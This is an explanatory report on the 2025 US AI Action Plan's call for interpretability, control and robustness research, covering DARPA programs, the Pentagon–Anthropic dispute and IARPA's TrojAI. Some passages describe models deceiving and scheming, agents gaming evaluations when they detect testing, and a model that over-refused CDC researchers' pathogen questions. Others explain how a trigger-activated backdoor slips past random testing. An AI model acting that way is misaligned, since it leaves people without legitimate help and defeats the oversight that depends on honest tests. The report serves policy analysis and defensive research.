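# Interpretability and robustness research in the 2025 US AI Action Plan

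## What did the July 2025 plan ask for?

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan sets out what President Donald Trump's administration wanted federal agencies to do about artificial intelligence, from faster permits for data centers to tighter enforcement of export controls on chips. Trump had called for it in Executive Order 14179, which he signed in his first days back in office. R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 policy goals in the plan, under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Much of the innovation part is about removing obstacles for companies, but it also includes a section on a scientific problem, on page 9, titled "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs."

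The entry has five sentences of reasoning and three recommended actions. Readers can check its wording in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan in a public database of AI laws and policies. According to the entry, technologists know in outline how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work but often cannot explain a particular output. That makes their behavior hard to predict, and unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense, national security or other settings "where lives are at stake." The entry's conclusion is that the United States could use AI more fully in national security if there were fundamental breakthroughs.

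This argument covers only explanation and prediction, not attempts to fool or hijack an AI system. The plan lists robustness against attack in the title and the actions but doesn't justify it separately.

### The three actions

The entry first recommends a "technology development program" under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. DARPA would work with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing and standards office in the Department of Commerce, to advance "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness." This is the entry's most concrete request, since it names a leader, two partners and a subject. The program became AI Forge in 2026.

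The entry also calls for the forthcoming National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which the government publishes periodically to guide federal research spending, to "prioritize fundamental advancements" in interpretability, control and robustness. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) leads work on the strategic plan, according to the action plan's entry on open-source AI. The entry before the one on interpretability calls for the strategic plan to prioritize research into new paradigms that make AI more capable. The action plan doesn't rank the two priorities, so OSTP could follow both recommendations by listing both.

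The last request is for a hackathon, a short, intensive event at which participants would test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities." The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF and academic partners "should coordinate" it, and none of them has the lead. The invitation is to "the best and brightest from U.S. academia," which leaves out anyone working abroad and the independent security researchers who find many of the flaws in ordinary software. A hackathon can find weaknesses in existing systems, which is part of the entry's goal, but a weekend or a week is too short for the fundamental research that would remove them.

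### Interpretability, control and robustness

The plan defines none of its three technical terms. Interpretability is research that makes the causes of an AI system's behavior understandable to people. Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues (2025) describe it as the science of "how AI works under the hood" in *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, written for the Federation of American Scientists. If a bank's software turns down a loan, for example, interpretability work would establish whether the reason was the applicant's income, a missed payment or a postcode.

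AI control, as AI Forge later used the term, covers techniques that make AI systems reliably carry out human intent and stay correctable. For example, a controllable AI assistant asked to tidy an inbox archives the newsletters, as its owner wanted, rather than deleting every message, and it stops when its owner tells it to. Safety researchers often use the term more narrowly, for safeguards that should hold even if the model works against them. The plan's wording also varies: "AI control systems" for the DARPA program, "control" for the strategic plan, and "use control" for the hackathon. In nuclear weapons security, "use control" means measures that prevent unauthorized use, and the Department of Energy, which maintains the US stockpile, is among the hackathon's proposed organizers. It is unclear whether the drafters had that meaning in mind.

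Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended under deliberate attack. For example, a robust spam filter still catches a scam when the sender replaces letters with digits and adds harmless text to the message.

A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. A spam filter made of ten written rules is very easy to explain, but a spammer who obtains the rules can quickly write messages that get past them. A phone's face lock may resist photographs and masks even though nobody, including its engineers, can say exactly which facial features it relies on. An assistant that strangers cannot trick may still do damage by following its owner's careless instruction literally. The distinction matters to a military buyer because a research program could produce excellent explanations of a targeting aid and leave an opponent just as able to deceive it.

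### The agencies

DARPA funds research at universities and companies instead of running its own laboratories. Its program managers, who typically stay for a few years, pick a technical problem, invite proposals, and can stop paying teams that miss their targets. Interpretability researchers disagree about what counts as success, and DARPA could give them fixed goals and test problems from military use.

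NSF funds research in most fields of science and is the main federal funder of university computing research. According to NSF's *Super Intelligence*, the agency has supported AI since the early 1960s and now invests over $700 million a year in it. NSF could bring in academic researchers and review their proposals. The plan also assigns it work on the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power, models and data.

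CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has the closest dealings with AI companies. The office has since been renamed, and its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's primary contact in government for testing. It leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, so it depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests. CAISI could bring to a research program its contact with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and its experience in measuring them.

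One product of such an agreement is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI released in October 2026 after joint work with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models answered in most cases even when they recognized that a question could serve harmful ends. This is a useful measurement of behavior, but it does not explain why the models answer, which is the sort of question the plan's entry called for research to settle.

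The center has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI and remain within NIST (NIST, 2025). On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which made "Super Intelligence" and "SI" the government's preferred terms for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Within a month, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

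The new name is confusing because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, as Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*, while Trump's rebranding applies it to all AI, including spam filters. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*) and left existing legal definitions in place for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The center's work seems to have changed less than its name. NIST still describes the office as industry's primary point of contact in the same sentence it used in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI." Anyone following the 2025 plan through government records has to search for both terms.

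### What the entry binds anyone to do

A "recommended policy action" creates no legal duty, because the plan is not a statute, regulation, or executive order. DARPA could have ignored the entry without breaking any law, and no researcher could have sued over the missing program. The plan's introduction, reproduced in the Center for a New American Security's commentary *Noteworthy* (2025), refers to "policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver." *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, a commentary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, calls them "nonbinding policy goals." The AGORA database tags the plan as "enacted," but that label is the database's own and doesn't give the plan legal force.

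The plan still matters to the agencies it names because they belong to the executive branch, and their leaders have reason to follow a published White House priority. They must do so with their existing legal powers and money from Congress. A president who wants more certainty that agencies will act can issue an executive order, and Trump issued three alongside the plan. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) noted in its first response that those orders dealt only with the parts of the plan that promote and accelerate AI development. Jenny Marron, its director of policy, asked whether the security parts would get orders too and, if not, what else would move agencies to act while the government was cutting budgets and staff.

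The entry has no budget, although its title begins with "Invest." It also has no deadline. The closest thing to one is in the plan's introduction, which describes the whole document as a set of goals for "near-term execution." The entry sets no standard for how much better people should be able to explain or predict a model before the government can call the research a success. The next entry, on evaluating AI systems, is more precise. It calls for CAISI to convene federal agencies and researchers "at least twice per year," which an outsider can verify.

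Evidence of delivery therefore has to come from ordinary government activity, and some kinds are stronger than others. A solicitation, which invites funding proposals, shows that an agency has turned the idea into a research task. A request for information is weaker evidence because it gathers input and cannot itself lead to an award. An award puts a named team to work. Spending has to be traced separately, because an agency can relabel existing projects without spending more. Staff also matter, because somebody has to choose the projects, supervise them and test what they produce. Results are the hardest test and take the longest to arrive. For this entry, a result would be a new method that lets someone foresee a failure, correct a system or withstand an attack when they previously could not.

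### Where the call came from

The administration asked the public for ideas in February 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, sent 26 recommendations on March 14. None dealt specifically with interpretability, but the group argued that businesses would fully embrace AI only once it could reliably avoid major errors, that this would take "new breakthroughs in the science of AI reliability," and that China might make them first. It proposed funding the AI Safety Institute well enough to attract top technical staff. The group was making a commercial and competitive case for roughly the same research that the plan later justified on national security grounds.

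Academic commenters defended federal funding of basic research in general, including work on robustness and interpretability, and warned that private funding tends to go to short-term applications. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that develops science policy proposals, was far more detailed in its comment and a June 2025 memo. As Stephenson and colleagues recount, it proposed shared benchmarks and common tasks, open-access resources, studies with the people who would use the explanations, and a repository of techniques. It also wanted the government to favor interpretable AI when buying systems for high-stakes uses, and to sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups so that they could red-team critical systems, meaning deliberately attack them to find weaknesses.

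The plan's entry covers the same subject as these proposals but includes few of the measures they recommend. Its hackathon loosely resembles the red-teaming idea, but the entry leaves out the procurement preference, the benchmarks and the repository. The procurement preference may be the most serious omission, since a buyer who insists on explanations gives companies a reason to work on them that a research grant does not. The shared subject is weak evidence that the proposals influenced the plan, because interpretability was a well-known problem by 2025 and the drafters hardly needed a public comment to learn of it.

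### First reactions

Few commentators objected to the entry, and they disagreed mostly about its size. Americans for Responsible Innovation was the most enthusiastic, and its *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* placed "a call for major investment" in the three fields at the heart of the plan. That reading relies on the entry's title, since the entry gives no dollar amount. Stephenson and colleagues welcomed the attention to interpretability as a promising step but warned that the plan as a whole would "remain aspirational without funding, proper staffing, and clear timelines." They thought the deep cuts then under way across the government were at odds with the plan's ambitions.

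In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, called the recommendations modest given the risks. It cited studies in which language models had deceived and schemed, and a warning from researchers at leading AI companies that people may be losing the ability to understand advanced models. AEI called the proposed partnership of DARPA, CAISI and NSF "a start," but said it lacked "the urgency and scale this issue demands" and wanted a dedicated national effort. It also found that about a third of the plan's actions had no lead agency, as is the case with the hackathon.

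Joe O'Brien, a researcher at IAPS, welcomed the DARPA program but wanted it to cover more security and reliability problems, especially those that industry neglects. He gave the example of interactions between AI systems, which may go wrong even if each system behaves well alone. IAPS also drew attention to CAISI's position. The plan mentions the center 17 times, but no statute established it, and its survival had been in doubt until shortly before the plan appeared.

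The agencies' priorities may have differed from the entry's. In a statement on the plan, NSF's chief of staff, Brian Stone, announced that major initiatives would follow within weeks: new AI research institutes, language-model infrastructure for science, testbeds for evaluating AI systems and the next phase of the National AI Research Resource. The testbeds are close to what the entry covers, but Stone did not mention interpretability or the program with DARPA.

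Caleb Withers, a researcher at CNAS, most valued the entry's view of the government as a customer. He wrote that AI could help military and intelligence agencies analyze data at great speed and scale if it was reliable. He thought these agencies should tell developers that they want systems they can understand, control and rely on, rather than wait for whatever industry produces.

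## Why did the plan argue from defense needs, and has the military acted accordingly?

The plan argues that developers often cannot explain a model's output, that unexplained behavior can be hard to predict, and that unpredictable systems can be hard to use where lives are at stake. It therefore calls for the government to invest in interpretability breakthroughs for the sake of national security.

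The case for government funding also depends on companies not doing the research anyway. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a 2026 guide for researchers by the initiative's organizers, says that national security problems "lack immediate commercial payoff" and that industry therefore leaves them "underfunded and under-explored."

The drafters did not explain why they argued from defense rather than, for example, medicine, but the choice fits the rest of the plan. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* describes the plan as treating AI as a winner-take-all contest between great powers, and counts about 19 actions that name the Defense Department. One entry in AGORA's copy of the plan calls for the armed forces to "aggressively adopt AI" while keeping its use "secure and reliable." On this view, research into reliability is a way to increase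 the military's use of AI.

The plan argues for robustness research in a different entry, on secure design. Attackers can corrupt a system's training data or feed it misleading inputs, and the plan holds the government responsible for protecting the systems it relies on.

### Does prediction require explanation?

The argument's weakest step is the one from explanation to prediction, since people can predict some things they can't explain. Surgeons have relied on general anesthetics since the 1840s, although researchers still argue about how the drugs produce unconsciousness. No army can explain exactly how a dog recognizes explosives, but a handler can measure how often it misses them by hiding samples in a hundred suitcases. Explanation doesn't guarantee prediction either. Physicists can write down the equations for a double pendulum, one rod swinging from the end of another, but they can't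 predict where it will be in a minute because tiny differences in the starting position grow so fast.

Commanders already trust systems whose inner workings they can't inspect, including people. The air force judges pilots by their training records and check flights, and limits what a new pilot may do alone.

The military has treated Claude, Anthropic's language model, in a similar way. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department and outside cloud providers run security tests and evaluations before each new Claude model goes into operational use. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behavior with baselines and with human responses. This procedure validates the model through testing and does not require anyone to explain its answers.

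Whether unpredictability rules out a use depends on whether a person can check the output before it is acted on. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's existing uses of Claude. An analyst can check a summary against the original documents before anyone acts on it. The third premise is much more persuasive for a system that acts before a person can check its output.

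### How much testing is enough?

Testing works well for common failures and becomes expensive for rare ones. Suppose that a system fails on any single trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, a tester sets that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

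Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials with no failures, or about 474,000 with one. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, the test would produce so few failures less than one time in 20.

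The department wants to give AI models to three million civilian and military personnel. If each of them asked one question a day, even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about 30 failures daily. That might be tolerable if the failures were flawed summaries, but not if they were misidentified targets.

Running the trials takes much less time than grading them. At ten seconds each, a thousand copies of a model could finish 300,000 trials in under an hour, far more than live exercises with vehicles and troops could manage. But if a person needs five minutes to judge each answer, the grading takes 25,000 hours, which is more than twelve years of full-time work.

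The calculation also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the real use. Rewording one question 300,000 times does not produce 300,000 independent trials, and a targeting aid's record over desert is weak evidence of its error rate over snow. A replacement model is a different system, so testing has to start over.

An enemy deliberately breaks the assumption by searching for the one input in 100,000 that causes a failure and then using it every time. The models may also make the test unreliable, since DARPA's guide warns that capable agents can game an evaluation once they detect that they are in one.

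Interpretability could help here. If researchers knew which features of an image a targeting aid relied on, they could work out whether snow would confuse it and which old test results still applied to a new version. Testers can predict a system's behavior without being able to explain it, but an explanation might let them predict more from fewer trials. This is a more modest premise than the plan's. Better testing methods could provide some of the same benefit, and the plan's entry on evaluations also calls for research into those.

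### Do companies neglect this work?

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the June announcement of the program, repeats the claim that industry has left these problems underexplored. Neither the announcement nor the guide gives figures for what companies spend. The claim is hard to believe if it covers reliability in general. A business that lets an AI agent issue refunds wants to know when the agent will go wrong, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published interpretability research. DARPA also acknowledges commercial efforts in its guide, where it promises to complement them without duplicating them.

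The claim is more convincing for problems that few civilian customers have. Hardly any company needs an agent that can handle information at several classification levels without leaking it between them, or a vision system that still works when an opposing army tries to deceive it. Companies may also underinvest in research that would benefit them if their competitors could copy the results. DARPA seems to have this in mind when it calls the work "pre-competitive," a term for research that rivals can share.

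Amodei's February 2026 statement complicates the argument that industry neglects defense reliability research. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make AI reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the department had not accepted. This is one side's account of a bitter negotiation, and he did not describe the terms. If it is accurate, a leading AI company volunteered for this research about three months before DARPA announced that industry was not focusing on it.

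The department could also make interpretability commercially rewarding by favoring interpretable AI in its purchasing, as the Federation of American Scientists had proposed.

### What the military asked for

On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) told suppliers what it wanted in three coordinated memoranda. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes them as setting a "wartime-speed" agenda for AI, data and innovation. In its AI strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) cited the AI Action Plan and directed the whole force to become "AI-first." Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered seven leading projects, each to give a first demonstration within six months. One is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution,"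 meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it.

Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ..." Alignment here means how closely a system's behavior matches what people intend, which is close to what AI Forge calls control.

His purchasing criteria also omit interpretability and resistance to attack. The department is to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and a supplier's ability to support this "shall be a primary procurement criterion." Another primary criterion is "model objectivity," by which he meant truthful answers free of ideological tuning. Contracts for AI services must also allow "any lawful use." The strategy uses the word "interpretable" once, in the description of a project on deterrence. Its classified annex may contain more on these subjects.

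The 30-day target is hard to reconcile with the amount of testing needed to show that failures are rare. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 in that time, testers would have to run and grade 10,000 trials a day without a single failure, then repeat this for the next model.

Hegseth also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate blockers, and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board cannot waive testing that the law requires, so it can shorten the process but not abolish it. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink likewise told every leader "to dismantle barriers."

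There is a serious case for deploying military AI quickly. If an opponent's AI finds targets faster, American soldiers may die while a safer system waits for approval. Newer models are often more reliable than older ones, so a year of certification can leave troops with a less reliable one. Real use also uncovers problems that laboratory tests miss, which is why Hegseth wanted feedback from operators "within days not years."

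That last argument works better for an office assistant than for a weapon. Three million users would generate 300,000 trials in a morning, but they can report only the errors they notice, and with a weapon the first error may kill someone. Hegseth told the AI office to measure deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, and a system can score well on all three while making rare, serious mistakes. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering*, published by the National Defense University, Annett warns that emphasis on fast decisions tends to make agreement with multinational norms a lower priority.

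The strategy also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI," a policy the plan had endorsed. The plan recommended that the department keep refining its toolkits for the policy, which Breaking Defense describes as detailed checklists for officials who run AI programs. Six months later, Hegseth put the term in quotation marks under a heading that rejected "Utopian Idealism," and ordered the AI office to bring all existing guidance into line with his memorandum.

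### Weapons testing and autonomy

In May 2025, two months before the plan, Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff. The office independently checks whether weapons work by overseeing realistic trials of ships, aircraft, missiles and software. The cut was therefore not aimed at AI, but it left fewer specialists to judge AI-enabled weapons just as the department wanted to field more of them.

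The main rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It allows these weapons but requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also calls for realistic testing, with more tests after a system is changed. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding. A year after the update, in remarks carried by the 315th Airlift Wing, the defense official Michael Horowitz said the department was "laser focused on ensuring trust and confidence in the technology."

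The directive comes closer than any other military policy to the plan's argument, because it makes the use of a dangerous system depend on evidence about its behavior. That evidence comes from tests, which a weapon could pass without anyone understanding its inner workings. The directive is a departmental rule, not a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board's waiver power, as worded, could cover parts of it.

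### The dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the month of the plan, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. That autumn, they began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. It refused, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems.

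Both sides talked about reliability, but they meant different things by it. Anthropic worried that the model would make mistakes. Amodei wrote that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough" for weapons that select and engage targets without a human, although he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. He objected to mass surveillance mainly on civil liberties grounds, but the company also had a technical worry that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

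The department was worried about the supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a March 2 memorandum that the department would have to "operate a black box controlled by a hostile party," possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that Michael took this as a sign that the company might make its software stop working, while Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding. Michael also oversaw DARPA, the agency that the plan had asked to work on AI interpretability.

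Anthropic replied that once the department has deployed a model, the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and that the model does not change on its own. Sharon Swingle, a Justice Department lawyer, still told appeals judges in May that the company clearly could interfere with critical military operations, as WTOP's *Appeals court judges appear to be divided over Pentagon's legal dispute* (2026) reports. In the California case, the government's lawyers came to rely on a different argument, that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update.

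Ordinary testing gives little protection against a poisoned model. Suppose a saboteur trains a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular eight-letter string. There are about 209 billion such strings, so 300,000 random prompts would almost certainly miss it. A reliable method for inspecting the model's internals might find it. The plan's premises apply fully to this case, and the department could have used them to argue for more interpretability research or for stricter inspection of every supplier.

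The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the department's record for its designation of Anthropic never discussed why the department's own tests would fail to catch hidden biases. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so opacity cannot explain why the department excluded Anthropic and not its competitors. The remaining reason was distrust of the company. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and on August 27 it set aside the designation, which rested on a law against sabotage by an "adversary."

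A federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way, 2–1, on September 25 in a case about a parallel designation under a broader 2018 law. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable," and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In the ruling, which Bot Mutiny quotes, the majority accepted that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions" but held that its motives do not matter under the 2018 law. The majority reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use systems "trapped in amber." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

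The majority's point about updates applies to every supplier. The faster the department replaces its models, the more often it has to trust whoever trained the new one, and the less time it has to check. Constantin (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree to do so, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

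The dispute was largely about who decides how the military may use AI. The department held that the law and the commander in chief set the limits on military force, and that no supplier should have a veto. Anthropic argued that a manufacturer knows where its product fails and may decline to sell it for those uses. Neither side publicly proposed settling the dispute with evidence. Amodei named no test or failure rate that would lead Anthropic to lift its restriction on autonomous weapons, and the department wanted permission for all lawful uses before any such test.

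There appears to be no public example of the department making a deployment depend on interpretability evidence. Claude had to pass security reviews and behavioral evaluations, which may have included some attempts to attack it, and passing them is partial evidence of robustness. But the military bought and used these models for two years without waiting for the breakthroughs that the plan said would allow fuller use.

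### Civilian needs

The drafters could have made a civilian argument for interpretability research. In the plan's entry on adoption, they blamed the slow adoption of AI in fields such as health care partly on "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology." Interpretability research is an obvious response to a lack of understanding, but for those fields they proposed national standards and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI tools under supervision.

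Supporters of the defense framing expect the benefits to spread beyond the military. DARPA predicts in its guide that AI Forge can "ultimately benefit the entire field," and Erwin Gianchandani of NSF said in the June announcement that the program would serve "all Americans." This is plausible for general methods, since a technique that traces the cause of a model's output should work on a medical model as well as a military one.

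Research problems chosen for defense needs may not cover civilian failures, which can look quite different. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of their prompts, and Anthropic had to adjust it for the agency's work. When an assistant refuses to discuss a pathogen with a disease researcher, that is a reliability problem unrelated to enemy attack or the pace of battle.

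In the plan's argument, an explanation is useful because it helps a commander predict what a system will do. Civilians may also need explanations for reasons other than prediction. Someone denied a bank loan wants to know why, and US law generally requires the lender to tell them. A model with a known, tiny error rate could be predictable enough for the commander, but the bank could still be unable to explain the denial.

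## What had federal research programs already achieved?

The argument that the military needs AI it can understand was about ten years old when it appeared in the plan. DARPA drew up its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the program's software toolkit. In its budget request for fiscal 2020, DARPA (2019) told Congress that AI systems must be able to explain their rationale before military leaders would feel confident enough to deploy them.

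By July 2025, federal agencies had funded about ten programs on explanation, robustness or evidence of safety. The older ones dealt mostly with image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and with agents that play video games. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after XAI had ended, so the value of the early results depends on how well they apply to language models.

### Did explanations improve people's decisions?

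XAI received $17.4 million in fiscal 2018 and $18.8 million in 2019, and DARPA requested $26.1 million for 2020. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the teams, said its four-year contract was worth close to $8 million.

Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that users should be able to understand AI systems and trust them "appropriately." Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so an explanation that only made users more confident would not meet this goal.

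Some teams built models whose structure people could read. Others modified neural networks to produce explanations along with their answers, or fitted a simpler model to a finished model's behavior without examining its internals.

The program's most useful decision was to test the explanations on about 12,700 people. In his 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, DARPA's Matt Turek reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations, but performed better with them only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, and they could hurt performance if they took too much effort to interpret.

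In one of Turek's examples, researchers showed radiologists images chosen to explain how a classifier diagnosed collapsed lungs. The radiologists could then predict the classifier's diagnosis better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. This is directly relevant to the plan's argument because it shows that an explanation can help people predict a system, at least when the system gives one of two answers about one scan.

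The Charles River team found that some systems had no coherent strategy to explain. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent the team trained to play the Atari game Amidar. The agent seemed to dodge enemies skillfully, but the team's software couldn't produce a sensible explanation of its moves. After much debugging, the researchers changed the game slightly, such as by removing enemies or marking part of the board as already visited, and the agent's score collapsed. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations and couldn't adapt to new ones.

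The researchers made this useful discovery about reliability by changing the environment and watching the agent's behavior. Their attempt at explanation only gave them a reason to run that test.

The team's final study went better. Participants defended a base in the strategy game StarCraft II and could hand half of their troops to an AI helper that did well in some situations and badly in others. After studying explanations of the helper's past decisions, they understood it better and scored higher. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of a significant improvement without the explanations. They had simplified the game because an earlier version was too complex to explain to a layperson in about an hour, which suggests that a general-purpose model would be hard to explain to a busy officer.

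Other XAI researchers had less success. At Oregon State University, Burnett (2021) and her colleagues compared four combinations of explanations and found that none was clearly best. Outside the program, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) found that an AI's prediction tended to make people more accurate, but found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation helped further. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together, and suggested that researchers give explanations less attention.

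Newer evidence is more favorable. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to pool results from 420 papers on generative AI. They found that people gained more from working with an AI when it explained itself. This doesn't prove that the explanations caused the larger gain, because the experiments that included them may have differed in other ways. On average, people working with AI still did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

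A helpful explanation may also be false. LIME, a widely used tool, explains a prediction by varying the input and fitting a simple model to the resulting predictions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) criticizes such tools for confusing correlation with causation, and warns that they can highlight variables with no statistical relationship to the outcome. A language model can likewise write a persuasive reason for an answer it produced another way. Interpretability researchers have since put more effort into tracing what inside a model causes its outputs, which the XAI user studies mostly didn't test.

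### GARD and SABER

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program aimed to protect AI from deliberate attacks. Announcing the program, DARPA (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. Researchers had already proposed dozens of defenses, but most worked only against the particular attack they were built for. GARD sought defenses against broad categories of attack and a theory of why models are vulnerable. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team on a four-year, multimillion-dollar project (Intel, 2020).

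GARD's best-documented products are tools for testing defenses. DARPA's *GARD* page lists a virtual testbed called Armory, a collection of photographs containing adversarial patches (printed patterns that confuse object detectors), and training material from Google on evaluating defenses. It also lists the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that other researchers had started and GARD's teams improved. Armory lets researchers change an attack scenario and check whether a defense still works (DARPA, 2021). This corrects a common weakness in earlier research, where a defense could look strong because its inventors had tested it only against attacks they expected.

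GARD wound down in 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for the program in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Turek, by then deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses." That description compares them with other defenses, so a commander couldn't use it to judge how often a determined attacker would get through.

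DARPA's SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) program moved from the laboratory towards military equipment. DARPA solicited tools that a red team could use to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems, including autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft, under operational conditions. According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts SABER solicitation*, the agency issued the solicitation on March 12, 2025, four months before the plan, with responses due on May 6. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists one award, to BAE Systems, dated February 1, 2026, six months after the plan.

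### Hidden triggers and the move to language models

The dispute with Anthropic was partly about whether a supplier could deliver a poisoned model that passes ordinary tests. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the intelligence agencies, had already spent several years on that problem. It announced its program, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), in 2019, started work in 2020 and held one of the last test rounds in October 2024. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues published the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026.

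A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a yellow sticker in a photograph. NIST staff trained large sets of models, some with trojans and some without. Research teams then submitted detection software, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen, making cheating difficult. Outsiders could also compete through a public leaderboard.

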